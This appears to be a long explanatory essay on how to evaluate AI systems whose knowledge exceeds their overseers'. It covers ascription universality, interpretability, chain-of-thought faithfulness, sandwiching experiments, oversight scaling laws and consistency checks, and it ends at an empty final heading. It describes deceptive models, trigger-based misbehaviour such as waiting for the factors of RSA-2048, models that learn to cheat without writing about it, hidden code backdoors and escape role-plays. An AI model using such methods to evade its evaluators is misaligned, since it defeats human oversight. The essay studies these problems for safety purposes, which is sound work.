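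Whether a group of judges is universal depends on who is observing it, and this matters more when developers limit what each judge may read. If the restricted group loses a skill such as the fluent translator's, it is not universal from the point of view of anyone who has that skill. The developers would have to judge the group as if they lacked the skill too.

Dai asked why anyone should trust such a point of view. Christiano replied that if somebody who knows little chemistry would expect an AI system to be safe, people should be fairly reassured overall, even though a chemist might foresee a chemical accident. This argument is more convincing for accidents than for tricks, since a system trained against evaluators who know no chemistry may learn to hide things in the chemistry. Christiano also called the question an artefact of a deficient definition and expected the definition to change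 before it mattered.

### Must the evaluator know everything the observer knows?

One commenter on Christiano's definition imagined an observer who has just thought of a random number. Nobody else can know the number, so no evaluator meets the condition. Similarly, if the observer has privately seen a coin land heads, and X is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the observer's estimate of X is 1 and the evaluator's is 1/2.

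The commenter suggested another condition:

E[X | E¹[X]] = E[X | E¹[X], Φ(E¹, E²)]

This means that once the observer has heard the evaluator's estimate of X, learning anything else about the two sets of beliefs should not change the observer's own estimate. It works for the coin example, because the observer still expects 1 whatever anyone else believes.

Christiano gave a counterexample with two envelopes, one containing a 0 and the other a 1. The evaluator has looked inside both, but only the observer knows that X is the number in the second envelope. The evaluator therefore estimates X at 1/2, and hearing this tells the observer only that the two numbers differ. If the observer then learns that the evaluator believes the second envelope contains the 1, the observer's estimate rises from 1/2 to 1. The new condition fails even though the evaluator knows everything about the envelopes.

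Developers could reduce the problem by telling the evaluator what they know. They can easily tell it which envelope counts, but it is harder to teach it to judge the tone of a business letter. Christiano agreed that a better definition should capture the main idea without requiring the evaluator to know every fact the observer knows.

### Can anyone tell what a system believes?

The researcher Stuart Armstrong doubted the step that ascribes beliefs to a computation. He had argued that nobody can work out an agent's preferences from its behaviour alone, even by favouring simple explanations, because the agent may be irrational in ways its behaviour does not reveal. He expected the same difficulty with beliefs. In his view, people who interpret an imperfect agent have to make their own assumptions about how it is irrational, so they assign beliefs to it rather than discover them.

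The system that recommends the rail line may want the city to benefit and mistakenly believe that the line will be busy. It may instead know that the line will be empty and want the planners' approval. The recommendation is the same in both cases.

Christiano said he was not assuming that there is a fact of the matter about what a system believes. The evaluator has to dominate the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to the system, so nobody has to choose between the two explanations of the recommendation. If the old records inside the system show that the line will be empty, the evaluator has to know that too. Adding strange ascriptions does no harm. Someone might decide that an addition program has beliefs about what pleases God, but nothing the program computes would make those beliefs accurate, so they are easy to dominate.

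This answers part of Armstrong's objection. People still have to decide which methods are reasonable, and their choice can change whether an evaluator passes. A bad evaluator will pass if they rule out the method that detects the system's knowledge of the old records, and even an excellent one will fail if they allow a method that works out the passenger numbers by itself.

In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Evan Hubinger describes a related gap. Suppose a system deceives its developers, and someone replaces it with a huge table that lists its answer to every possible input. The table gives the same deceptive answers but contains no reasoning that would reveal the deception, so a method that examines only what happens inside the final system might judge it honest. Hubinger does not expect anyone to build such a table, but something similar can happen when the planning takes place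 during training and the finished model contains only the results.

Christiano replied that the evaluator can easily dominate the table but must also dominate the training process that produced it, which may be hard. He gave the same answer to the worry that a developer who tries enough systems will eventually find one that fools the evaluator. The evaluator needs all the information used in selection, including the reasons for keeping one system and rejecting the others. Understanding the finished model perfectly would therefore not be enough if the evaluator could not also understand the training.

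Hubinger also gives another definition, in which a system is universal if its stated beliefs contain as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. This makes universality a kind of honesty, because the system must state everything it knows but doesn't have to know more than other computations. Christiano thought this was probably the better approach in the long run, although it was a little harder to use in his arguments. Geoffrey Irving had been calling a similar property "belief closure" at OpenAI.

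### Convincing but invalid arguments

Shah notes that an observer might trust an evaluator for bad reasons. Suppose the idealised evaluator searches perfectly for the advice people find most informative. It may find an argument that is wrong but so persuasive that no observer would doubt it. The observer would then trust the evaluator over the system whatever either said, and the evaluator would meet the definition. This is the old problem of rewarding whatever convinces judges, but with a perfect search.

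Shah thought, but was not sure, that Christiano hoped to prevent this by restricting judges to simple inputs and by having the group check its own work. Such a check might also catch an attack that misleads the group without misleading any single judge. A second group reads a record of the first group's questions and answers and looks for the best argument that something went wrong. It then decides three times whether the record is safe given that argument, and the majority decision stands. If an attack has taken over part of the first group, some part of the computation contains the reason the attack should work, so a universal second group would know that reason too.

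Like any majority vote, this reduces only independent mistakes, so it does not stop an argument that misleads the second group every time. The check also assumes that the second group is universal, so it can't show that people should trust that group.

Adam Shimi, who wrote a detailed explanation of the definition in 2020, at first also thought that relying on an observer was too weak, because the observer might not be clever enough to see a danger. Hubinger reminded him that the condition covers whatever the observer might learn about the beliefs of the evaluator and the system, so an observer who could change their mind after studying those beliefs closely would not meet it. Shimi then found the condition stronger than it had looked, but he was still not sure it was strong enough. It does not cover other kinds of evidence. For example, if the rail line opens and its trains run empty, the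 observer should trust that evidence over the evaluator's forecast.

### An open problem

Shimi reads Christiano's definition mainly as stating an open problem. Universality is a set of intuitions that still needs a precise definition, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem was already a precise claim and needed a proof. Shimi considers ascription universality a partial answer. This definition leaves open which methods of ascribing beliefs are reasonable and what an observer's trust is worth. It also relies on a conjecture that Shimi believes but cannot prove, that every rule of thumb that works well has a reasonably simple explanation.

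He says a solution would be useful because an evaluator that understood everything a computation knows could expose deception. It could also find out why an unsafe system performs well and use the same strategy safely, so developers would give up less performance by choosing a safe system. Yet apart from Shah's newsletter and Hubinger's reply, Shimi found almost no discussion of the idea on the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss such proposals.

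In 2021, a researcher whom Hubinger was mentoring addressed part of the problem by rewriting Christiano's definition without the word "belief", which covers several different things in the original. The new version refers instead to facts that people can understand and that influence what a computation does. It needs a theory of cause and effect to exclude facts that have no influence, but does not supply one. A commenter asked what epistemic dominance would look like concretely and what observations would show that it held.

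The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for explaining what something does by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) gives a formal counterpart for random processes that have inputs and outputs. Such a theory could make the first step of Christiano's definition more exact, but someone would still have to compare the ascribed beliefs with the evaluator's.

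Another approach is to look for knowledge inside a model that makes good predictions. Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses a toy world in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. Gliders are small patterns that move across the grid. Scientists who don't know the rules notice that a signal at sensor A often precedes one at sensor B, and suspect that gliders are the cause. They also have a model that starts with 10% of the cells alive, simulates 1,000 steps and reproduces this sequence of signals. To find the gliders in the model, the Center proposes looking for an argument that explains why the sequence is so common. The argument starts by treating events as independent, and should end up reflecting the fact that gliders travel from A to B. The scientists already have the idea of a glider and only need to find where the model represents it, but an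 evaluator may have to find knowledge for which people have no concept.

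## Which kinds of reasoning might escape a human-built evaluator?

How an evaluator could find out what a system knows depends on how the system reasons. Christiano ends *Towards formalizing universality* by discussing four cases very informally. He uses HCH, the imagined tree of people, as the evaluator and assumes it can weigh evidence as a careful statistician would.

In three of the cases, the system searches many programs for one that correctly predicts the answers to old questions, then uses it on new questions. This is a simplified picture of machine learning. The evaluator can see the old questions and answers.

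The evaluator can't ignore a program just because nobody understands how it works. A program that labels photographs may detect a curve that usually appears in pictures of dogs. If the program labelled earlier photographs correctly, people have reason to think it is also right about the curve in a new one, so the evaluator has to take the curve into account too.

### Explicit deduction

In the easiest case, the program draws a few conclusions from the facts it receives and some fixed axioms, such as the rules of poker and "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". Its knowledge then consists of the axioms and what follows from them.

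The evaluator can work out how probable the old answers would be if the axioms were true, and apply Bayes' rule:

P(axioms given the data) ∝ P(data given the axioms) × P(axioms)

Suppose Bob bluffs in 50 of 100 hands, and twitches in 30 of those and 10 of the others. This record is about 5,600 times as probable if he twitches in 60% of bluffs and 20% of honest hands as it is if he twitches 40% of the time whether or not he is bluffing. An evaluator that initially gave the axiom a 0.1% chance against that alternative would now give it about 85%. It can then follow the program's deductions about the next hand and reach the same conclusions.

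The record supports the axiom only for situations like those in it. If Bob bluffs exactly when he has bad cards, "he twitches when he lies" and "he twitches when he has bad cards" fit the record equally well, but they lead to different conclusions if he twitches while talking about his tax return. The argument also works only if people can understand the axioms. A program could deduce just as strictly from axioms about quantities that people have no concept of.

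### A room with Alice and Bob in it

A program can also answer questions by simulating a physical situation in a model of physics and reading the answer off the result. If its past answers have been right, the evaluator can infer that the model is probably accurate, as it did with the axiom about Bob's eyes, and then run the model itself.

An evaluator could run the model without understanding what it computes, just as the clerks could run a language model without learning anything about the rail line. Christiano imagines a program that simulates, atom by atom, a room containing Alice and Bob. Alice alone consists of about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. Their positions determine whether she is sitting down and what she says to Bob, but the output is a list of positions and contains no reference to Alice.

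The evaluator therefore needs a bridging hypothesis, a rule that connects low-level physical facts with facts in everyday terms. It could look for one like this:

1. Propose a rule that picks out the atoms that make up Alice, Bob and the door.
2. Check the rule against what people know about rooms. Alice should be in one place at a time and should not pass through Bob.
3. Check it against recorded facts that played no part in finding it. If Alice really left at 3:15, her atoms should go through the door at 3:15.
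4. If the rule passes, use it to answer questions that the records don't cover, such as whether she took Bob's keys.

If a wrong rule has a 50% chance of passing each check, it will pass 20 independent checks about once in a million tries. Christiano hopes that finding the right rule is not much harder than finding the program. To answer questions such as "Did Alice leave before Bob?", the program must already contain some way of identifying Alice and the door from atoms, and the evaluator can start from that.

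However, if the old questions were only about who was in the room, the program could answer them without a rule for inferring moods from atoms. The evaluator would have to find that rule itself, and its checks might not distinguish the correct rule for "Alice is angry" from a rule for "Alice looks angry to anyone watching", because both would pass nearly all of them. The SmartVault's reporter posed the same problem, because reporting what people would believe fitted the training data as well as reporting the truth. Christiano also has to assume that some reasonable method ascribes beliefs about Alice to a simulation of atoms.

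### A table without labels

People already understand deduction and simulation. Christiano expects that many other methods work well but would seem alien to people, and he describes one in detail. A program forecasts whether the stock market will rise today by filling in a square table of numbers. The number in the top left corner is its forecast. Here is a tiny version with invented numbers, and with labels that the program itself doesn't have:

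| | Market rises | Interest rates fall | Oil price falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Market rises** | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| **Interest rates fall** | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| **Oil price falls** | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Each number is the probability that the events in its row and column both happen. Where the row and column are the same, it is the probability of that one event. The market has a 60% chance of rising, interest rates have a 40% chance of falling, and there is a 35% chance of both. If rates fall, the market therefore has an 88% chance of rising (0.35/0.40).

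The table must follow certain rules to stay consistent. For example, if the morning news reports that rates have fallen, "rates fall and oil falls" is as probable as "oil falls", so the program must make those two numbers equal. Many tables satisfy the rules, and the program chooses the one with the highest log determinant, which is roughly the table with the fewest connections beyond those the rules require.

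The developers chose this program because its forecasts were good, which means they compared only the top left number with what happened. If it did well on 1,000 days, the evaluator can conclude that the next forecast will probably be good too, but not that the second row is about interest rates or that the 88% is accurate. If someone swapped the labels "interest rates fall" and "oil price falls", every forecast would stay the same, but the table's claims about rates and oil would change. Twenty labels can be matched to 20 unlabelled rows in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways.

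The evaluator could look for an argument that explains why the method works. Christiano can give a kind of argument for this method, but he doesn't want the evaluator to depend on such arguments. Finding one may be much harder than finding the program, and a version that people can follow may be much longer than the program. He also doubts that every good method has a clean argument in its favour.

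So the evaluator has to learn what the table means from the program's behaviour and success. The program's rules contain some clues. For example, if the program applies a particular rule to the second row exactly on the days when the news reports an interest rate cut, that row is probably about interest rates. A full set of labels would explain all the rules together, which may be simpler than listing each rule separately.

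The evaluator can then explain the program's success in two ways:

- The program follows rules that fit the labels, and choosing the highest-scoring table happens to produce good forecasts.
- With these labels, tables that score higher really do describe the world better.

One explanation for both the rules and the forecasts is that higher-scoring tables describe the world better, which gives the evaluator a reason to believe the 88%. Christiano hopes that this will be the simpler explanation whenever people would trust the table after careful thought. If it takes 20 fewer bits to describe than its rival, and each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability, it starts out about a million times more probable. If it takes 20 more bits, the evaluator will treat the rest of the table as a calculating device that provides no information about interest rates. Christiano calls the discussion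 speculative, partly because he has no formal theory of reasoning that applies to such cases.

Human intuition can raise the same problem. In another example from Christiano, people come to trust the intuitions of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan by proving some of the theorems he suggests. His intuitions also support claims that nobody can check. The proofs fit both the hypothesis that his intuitions are generally true and the hypothesis that they are true only where someone can check them.

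More successes do not distinguish between these hypotheses, because both predict every success. If the evaluator initially considers the less favourable one 1,000 times less probable, the ratio will be the same after 10,000 proofs. An evaluator that relied on 1,000 such methods should then expect about one of them to be reliable only where people can check it.

One commenter worried that the probability of the bad hypothesis could be close to 50% rather than one in 1,000. Christiano asked where that figure came from. He said such a method would probably be catastrophic only if it was working towards something, for example by telling the truth to earn people's trust and exploit it later. To rule this out, the evaluator has to know what is going on inside the method.

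### A system that designs its own successor

People can sometimes trust a method before it has a long record of success. For example, they can trust the results of a program that searches for mathematical proofs if it accepts only those that pass a proof checker. An AI system might similarly think of a better way to reason and adopt it after little testing.

Suppose process f designs a new process g. Because g has no track record, the evaluator cannot use the kind of statistical argument that worked for Bob's eyes. But if the evaluator knows everything f knows, it also knows why f expects g to work and can use that knowledge to examine g. For instance, a rail forecaster might switch to a formula that counts bus passengers who would change to the train. The evaluator should learn both the new formula and the evidence that persuaded the forecaster to adopt it.

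This argument assumes that the evaluator already understands f. If f reasons with something like the unlabelled table, it may have no reason for choosing g that people can follow. What the evaluator misses may also accumulate from one redesign to the next. If it has a 95% chance of learning everything important about each new process, its chance of doing so ten times in a row is only about 60%. Christiano is still tentatively optimistic about this case, but he worries much more about methods that work but are opaque.

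### Knowledge that stays in the training process

The deceptive reasoning may also have happened outside the system that the evaluator examines, as with Hubinger's table of a deceptive system's answers. *Nuances with ascription universality* suggests that distillation could produce something similar in practice. Distillation, which amplification relies on in every round, trains a model to reproduce what a larger or slower system does. If that system planned a deception, the trained model might learn only the answers the plan called for.

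Hubinger thinks the definition of universality is fairly easy to fix so that it includes the beliefs of every system that helped create the model. Guaranteeing anything about a real model could be much harder, because the developers would also have to make its training understandable.

They could not do this by reading all the training data. Someone reading 300 words a minute full-time would need about 200,000 years to read ten trillion tokens. Even with enough readers, checking the examples one at a time might miss what the model learns from them together. Qureshi summarises a conversation about this with Owain Evans, who also worked on Ought's experiments. Evans's leading explanation for some unexpected changes in behaviour is that training can change a model's idea of the character it is playing. This can happen even when every example looks harmless, because the model combines clues from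 the examples with what it already knows.

For example, 100 training answers might each mention a different taste or habit of the same notorious criminal. If each judge sees only one answer, the judge who reads about a favourite composer has no reason to object, and neither do the other 99. The group notices the problem only if somebody looks for what the answers have in common and knows enough about the criminal to recognise the pattern.

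### Behaviour in new situations

The dominance condition covers only what a system currently believes, so an evaluator could meet it and still be unable to predict how the system will behave later. For example, a system might behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048.

Christiano's remedy is a form of adversarial training. A second system, the adversary, describes such situations and tests how the first system responds, and developers then train the first system to behave well in them. The adversary must not describe a situation in which the system has already done something terrible, because every system would fail that test. Developers also have to decide how to handle situations that may be impossible. For example, a system might wait to misbehave until it sees a file whose SHA-512 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, is all zeros. Experts strongly suspect that such files exist,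 but nobody has proved it.

A commenter on the example suggested letting the adversary edit the system slightly, for instance by changing "if someone factors the number, behave badly" to "behave badly". Developers would then be suspicious of any system that became harmful after such a small change. The test might wrongly flag a safe system because it contains a part that predicts what a dangerous opponent will do. It could also miss a dangerous system if the condition is written in too tangled a way for any small change to expose it.

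Hubinger has worked on an approach in which a model given extra resources through amplification examines the same model without them. The amplified model should have all the ordinary model's knowledge, so it may be able to identify situations that would make the ordinary model misbehave. He argues that this depends on better tools for understanding how models work.

Ordinary testing cannot replace this kind of understanding. Developers usually draw test and training questions from the same collection. If a system answers 1,000 randomly chosen test questions without a serious failure, the developers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three in 1,000 questions from that collection. But if the collection covers only rail lines that opened before 2020, the result is weak evidence of how well the system will answer questions about a city where half the commuters have since started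 working from home.

### Harmful reasoning inside the group of judges

An evaluator made of people could become dangerous even if all of them mean well. In a tree of, say, 10¹⁰⁰ people, a message that gets its readers to pass it on would spread, whether or not it was true or useful. Selection among ideas on this scale could be much stronger than the natural selection that produced humans, and it might create harmful reasoning aimed at goals none of the people share. Christiano includes a large group like this among the computations that an evaluator should be able to understand.

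One reading of Yudkowsky's position leads to a similar worry. If a group's plans reliably bring about particular consequences far in the future, something must be reasoning about those consequences. If no member thinks that far ahead, the group as a whole must be doing it.

Christiano proposes checking the group with a filter:

1. The group answers a question and keeps a record of all its subquestions and answers.
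2. A checking group looks for the argument that would be most useful in deciding whether the record contains harmful reasoning.
3. It considers the record in the light of that argument and decides whether the record is acceptable. It does this three times.
4. If at least two of the three decisions are negative, the filter withholds the answer and returns a blank symbol.

Members of the original group rely on one another's answers, but the checking group treats the whole record as untrusted. The filter also applies to the checking group's own work. Harmful reasoning that could take over the original group must in some sense contain the reason the takeover would succeed, and a universal checking group would know that reason too.

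The three decisions make random failures less likely. Suppose a group of a given size fails with probability ε, and the checking group has to be k times as large and fails with probability kε. If the three decisions fail independently, the probability that at least two of them fail is

3(kε)² − 2(kε)³

If ε is one in a million and k is 10, each decision fails once in 100,000 times, but the majority fails only about three times in ten billion. If ε is 1% instead, each decision fails 10% of the time and the majority fails 2.8% of the time, more often than the original group does. So the filter helps only if the group is already quite reliable.

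A majority vote loses its advantage if the decisions tend to fail together. Suppose one decision in 100,000 fails, and a tenth of these failures come from records that mislead the checking group every time. The majority then fails at least once in a million times, so it is no more reliable than the original group. An idea that has survived by persuading huge numbers of people is likely to persuade similar people who read about it in a record. Christiano hopes that in such cases the harmful idea needs many people to carry it out, while a much smaller group can recognise it.

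The filter also needs a standard for what counts as harmful. The researcher whom Hubinger was mentoring in 2021 illustrates this with a story in which a trusted social welfare team proposes to turn everyone's skin blue, because this scores higher on its measures than any earlier proposal. A council of people finds a plausible reason for the plan and approves it, with terrible results. A filter that looked beyond the team's measures, at health records and what people have written about their bodies, would have stopped it. A commenter asked why this would be better than telling human supervisors to be careful. The story doesn't really answer the question, because it assumes that the filter recognises evidence the council missed.

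### Looking inside the system

Developers could also give the evaluator tools for reading a model's internal activity. Researchers can identify features, patterns that become active with a particular kind of content, and label each one after looking at the texts that activate it. Each label is a bridging hypothesis, which connects numbers inside the model with an idea that people understand. Researchers can also test a label by intervening. If they strengthen a feature labelled "empty trains" and the model lowers its passenger forecast, that is better evidence for the label than observation alone.

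These tools have revealed things that models do not report. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the addition, it described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the one. But the researchers said their method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it showed only part of what was going on.

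Labels can also be wrong. For example, the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested found political leaning instead of factual accuracy, and the researchers could tell only because they had the correct answers.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives the evaluator much more to read. For example, a model forecasting rail demand might write that old records suggest few passengers and then recommend the line anyway. Even a planner with little expertise would notice the contradiction. This works only if the model writes down what influenced its answer.

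In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time on average. OpenAI researchers found in the same year that penalising a model for writing about its plans to cheat could teach it to cheat without mentioning them. These models are now old, and the proportions may differ for newer ones. But the OpenAI result shows that developers cannot safely score written reasoning like any other output, because training can make the reasoning look better without changing what the model does.

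Reading internal activity and written reasoning can help an evaluator find many things that the answer leaves out, but universality requires the evaluator to know everything relevant that the system knows. No current method comes close to showing this for a large model. If labelled features accounted for 95% of a model's activity, what it had learned from the old rail records could still be in the remaining 5%, or spread over many features with other labels. People also choose labels from the concepts they already have, so they may give a familiar name to a feature that represents something they have never thought of.

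## How can an evaluation method be tested when nobody knows the right answers?

Suppose developers claim that their evaluator notices everything a rail forecaster knows that should count against its forecast. When people cannot judge the forecast, the developers have no correct verdicts to compare with the evaluator's, so they have to test it indirectly. There are five main ways to do this.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
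|---|---|---|
| Stand-in experiment | How often a method fails when the experimenters have the answers | Whether it works when nobody has them |
| Consistency check | That at least one of several answers is wrong | Which one is wrong, and whether consistent answers are right |
| Formal proof | That a statement follows from given axioms | Whether the statement expresses the question |
| Later outcome | Whether a forecast came true | Whether to act on the forecast today |
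| Unsolved question | That a system found an answer nobody had | How many good answers the checkers missed |

### Sandwiching

Ought's album reviews and most debate experiments are stand-in experiments. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a general design for such experiments, called sandwiching. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) explains it with her example of medical advice. A language model was trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, but also on much outdated research and many uninformed posts. People without medical training try to get reliable advice from it without consulting doctors or medical books. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded, and doctors grade the advice only after that.

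The model is "sandwiched" because its ability lies between that of the two groups. If the doctors find mistakes, the researchers change the method and start again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to grade the result when a system has more medical knowledge than any doctor.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version with a chat model. Participants answered multiple-choice questions and could ask the model anything. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. Others were about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. The experiment used published answers instead of experts.

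| Who answered | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Several participants with the model, by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, individual participants closed 55% of the gap between their unaided accuracy and the experts' on the exam questions, and 63% on the stories. But the participants were overconfident as a group. When their combined vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories.

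Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people who cannot fully specify or check a piece of software guide a model as it writes the requirements. The aim is a result close to what expert supervision would achieve.

### Why a handicapped judge may mislead

Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each task and left out the one who did best alone. On the exam questions, that person scored 84%, against 57% for the others. Leaving out the best performer preserved the design, which requires the model to know things that the participants don't. But it also made it harder to notice cases where a capable judge gains nothing from the model.

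The participants also saw the correct answer after every question. They learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second half, so the feedback probably did not change the result much. But judges could not get such feedback on questions that have no known answers.

A more basic problem is that the participants knew what a mistake in arithmetic looks like, while a much stronger system may make mistakes of a kind that no railway engineer has seen. On the other hand, an engineer knows far more than a hurried reader and may ask much better questions. The stand-in result could therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic, and the experiment cannot show which. It also cannot show whether the method would work as a training signal, because the chat model did not learn from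 the participants' verdicts.

The experimenters' own answers can also be wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had to correct errors in FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. If 5% of an answer key is wrong, a flawless system scores 95%, and a system that scores 97% must have reproduced some of the mistakes. As systems improve, a larger share of their apparent errors will be errors in the key.

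### When the gap grows

Researchers can also vary the handicap and see how quickly a method gets worse. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting past it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, where the chance that the Guard wins is

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

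Here E_G and E_H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini in that game. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini wins about 9% of the time.

Each model also had a general rating from users' votes on Chatbot Arena. Engels and colleagues assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and finally levels off, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. They used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the first Guard's.

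| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player with a secret hostile role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

These estimates already allow for oversight in steps, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, and Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best overall chance of success. That chance generally fell further with larger gaps. Debate looks much better than the other methods, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing.

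The games differed in who gained from greater ability. In debate, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis gained more than the Guards because they wrote more backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better.

The table's figures are calculated from fitted lines, and nobody ran the chains of oversight it describes. The calculation assumes that the lines continue without levelling off and that failures at different steps are unrelated. Another limitation is that the Houdinis deceived the Guards because they were instructed to. Developers most want estimates for models above the tested range, and those estimates depend entirely on the assumed shape of the lines.

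### Catching contradictions

Some tests don't require knowing the right answers. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.80 to the claim that a new railway line will carry at least four million passengers in its first year, and 0.35 to the claim that it will carry fewer. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.15. Anyone can therefore tell, without knowing anything about railways, that the errors total at least 0.15 and that at least one of the figures is off by 0.075 or more.

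*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this into a general method. The evaluator finds questions whose correct answers must be related in a certain way, whatever those answers are, and then checks whether the system's answers are related in that way.

The first test used chess, where programs are far better than people. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, turning the board around doesn't change who should win. Yet in 0.09% of 200,000 cases, the program Leela Chess Zero's evaluations of the same position differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In another position, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move it put the chance at 0%. An amateur can see that at least one of these evaluations is badly wrong.

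Such failures were rare, though a targeted search found up to nine times as many as random sampling. Forecasts from GPT-4, now a very old model, failed much more often. In 10.9% of cases, its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. Asking the model to consider both versions of the question reduced this to 2.9%, but strong contradictions between paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

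Later work measures contradictions by the profit someone could make betting against the forecaster. If the rail forecaster would pay 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the line is busy, and 35 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is not, someone can sell it both tickets for $1.15, pay out exactly $1, and keep 15 cents either way. Bets that guarantee a profit like this are called a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) calculates the largest guaranteed profit that a model's forecasts about stock returns allow. It found substantial contradictions, and irrelevant details in the questions could make them ten times worse.

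Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a related measure. If p is the probability of a claim and q that of its negation, the violation is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The measure is zero when p and q add up to 1. For the rail forecaster it is about 0.029, nearly three times the 0.01 limit at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. It is stricter with forecasts close to 0 or 1, where a small difference in probability matters more to someone placing bets.

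They then compared consistency with accuracy on questions whose outcomes they knew. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 0.80 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, and for some checks the correlation was above 0.9.

This makes consistency a useful early sign of accuracy, but making a forecaster more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusted forecasts until they no longer contradicted one another. Consistency improved on the checks that the program used but not on others, and accuracy did not improve. The rail example suggests why. Lowering both figures by 0.075 gives 0.725 and 0.275, which are perfectly consistent but badly wrong if the true chance of a busy line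 is 10%.

A more promising repair is to examine the reasoning behind conflicting forecasts before reconciling them. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a method that does this and reports gains in both consistency and accuracy. The gain in accuracy could be measured only on questions with known outcomes. Fluri and colleagues warn that passing simple checks is no reason to trust a system completely. A forecaster that shares all the planners' mistaken beliefs could pass every such check.

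### Proofs that nobody can follow

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier results. Formal proof is therefore one of the few cases where people can safely rely on an argument that none of them could follow, which could run to millions of steps, though they still have to trust the checker.

They still have to read the statement that the proof establishes. Suppose a mathematician asks an AI system to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes. A correct formal statement is that for every number n, there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. If the statement leaves out "greater than n", the pair 3 and 5 works for every n, and Lean will accept a one-line proof that doesn't settle the original problem.

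Some mistakes are harder to notice. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, so a formula that looks right on paper can mean something else in Lean. If a theorem's assumptions contradict one another, the checker will accept a proof of anything. A long statement may also depend on dozens of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means. Reading the definitions is much less work than reading a million-step proof, but it takes an expert.

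For some open problems, a program can check an answer without a proof. *The Endless Exam* (2026) asks models for mathematical constructions, which a program verifies within 60 seconds, and compares the valid ones with the best that mathematicians have published. This works even when nobody knows the best possible construction, but then the score does not show how far a model's answer is from it.

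Neither method applies to most practical questions. For example, nobody has a formal statement of "this line is worth building" that could be proved. A proof could show that a passenger forecast follows from its assumptions about fares and commuting, but people would still have to judge those assumptions.

### Waiting for the outcome

We can eventually check the forecast for the rail line by counting the passengers, but one count is little evidence of how reliable the forecaster is. Suppose a system claims to be 80% sure of its forecasts but is right only 70% of the time. After 100 forecasts, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, which is just small enough to detect the overconfidence, but a city that opens a line every five years would take 500 years to collect that many.

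Developers can save time by testing a system on past events, but it may have read about the outcomes. To avoid this, Paleka and colleagues used only events that happened after the models' training data ended. They also published 3,000 sets of related questions about events up to 2028, so that people can check forecasts for contradictions before the outcomes are known.

Some predictions can't be checked because acting on them prevents anyone from observing the outcome. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a court that jails a suspect because a model predicts another crime. Nobody will find out whether the suspect would have committed it. Similarly, a city that cancels a planned train line because of a pessimistic forecast never learns how many people would have used it. A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. For instance, a city that expects few passengers may run few trains,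 which can reduce the number of passengers.

Experiments can supply outcomes sooner. A city could run a bus along the proposed train route for a year and count the passengers, though people may use a train differently. Waiting for the outcome is a poor test for the particle accelerator that nobody understands, because the outcome may be the accident that the evaluator should have prevented.

### Questions that nobody has answered

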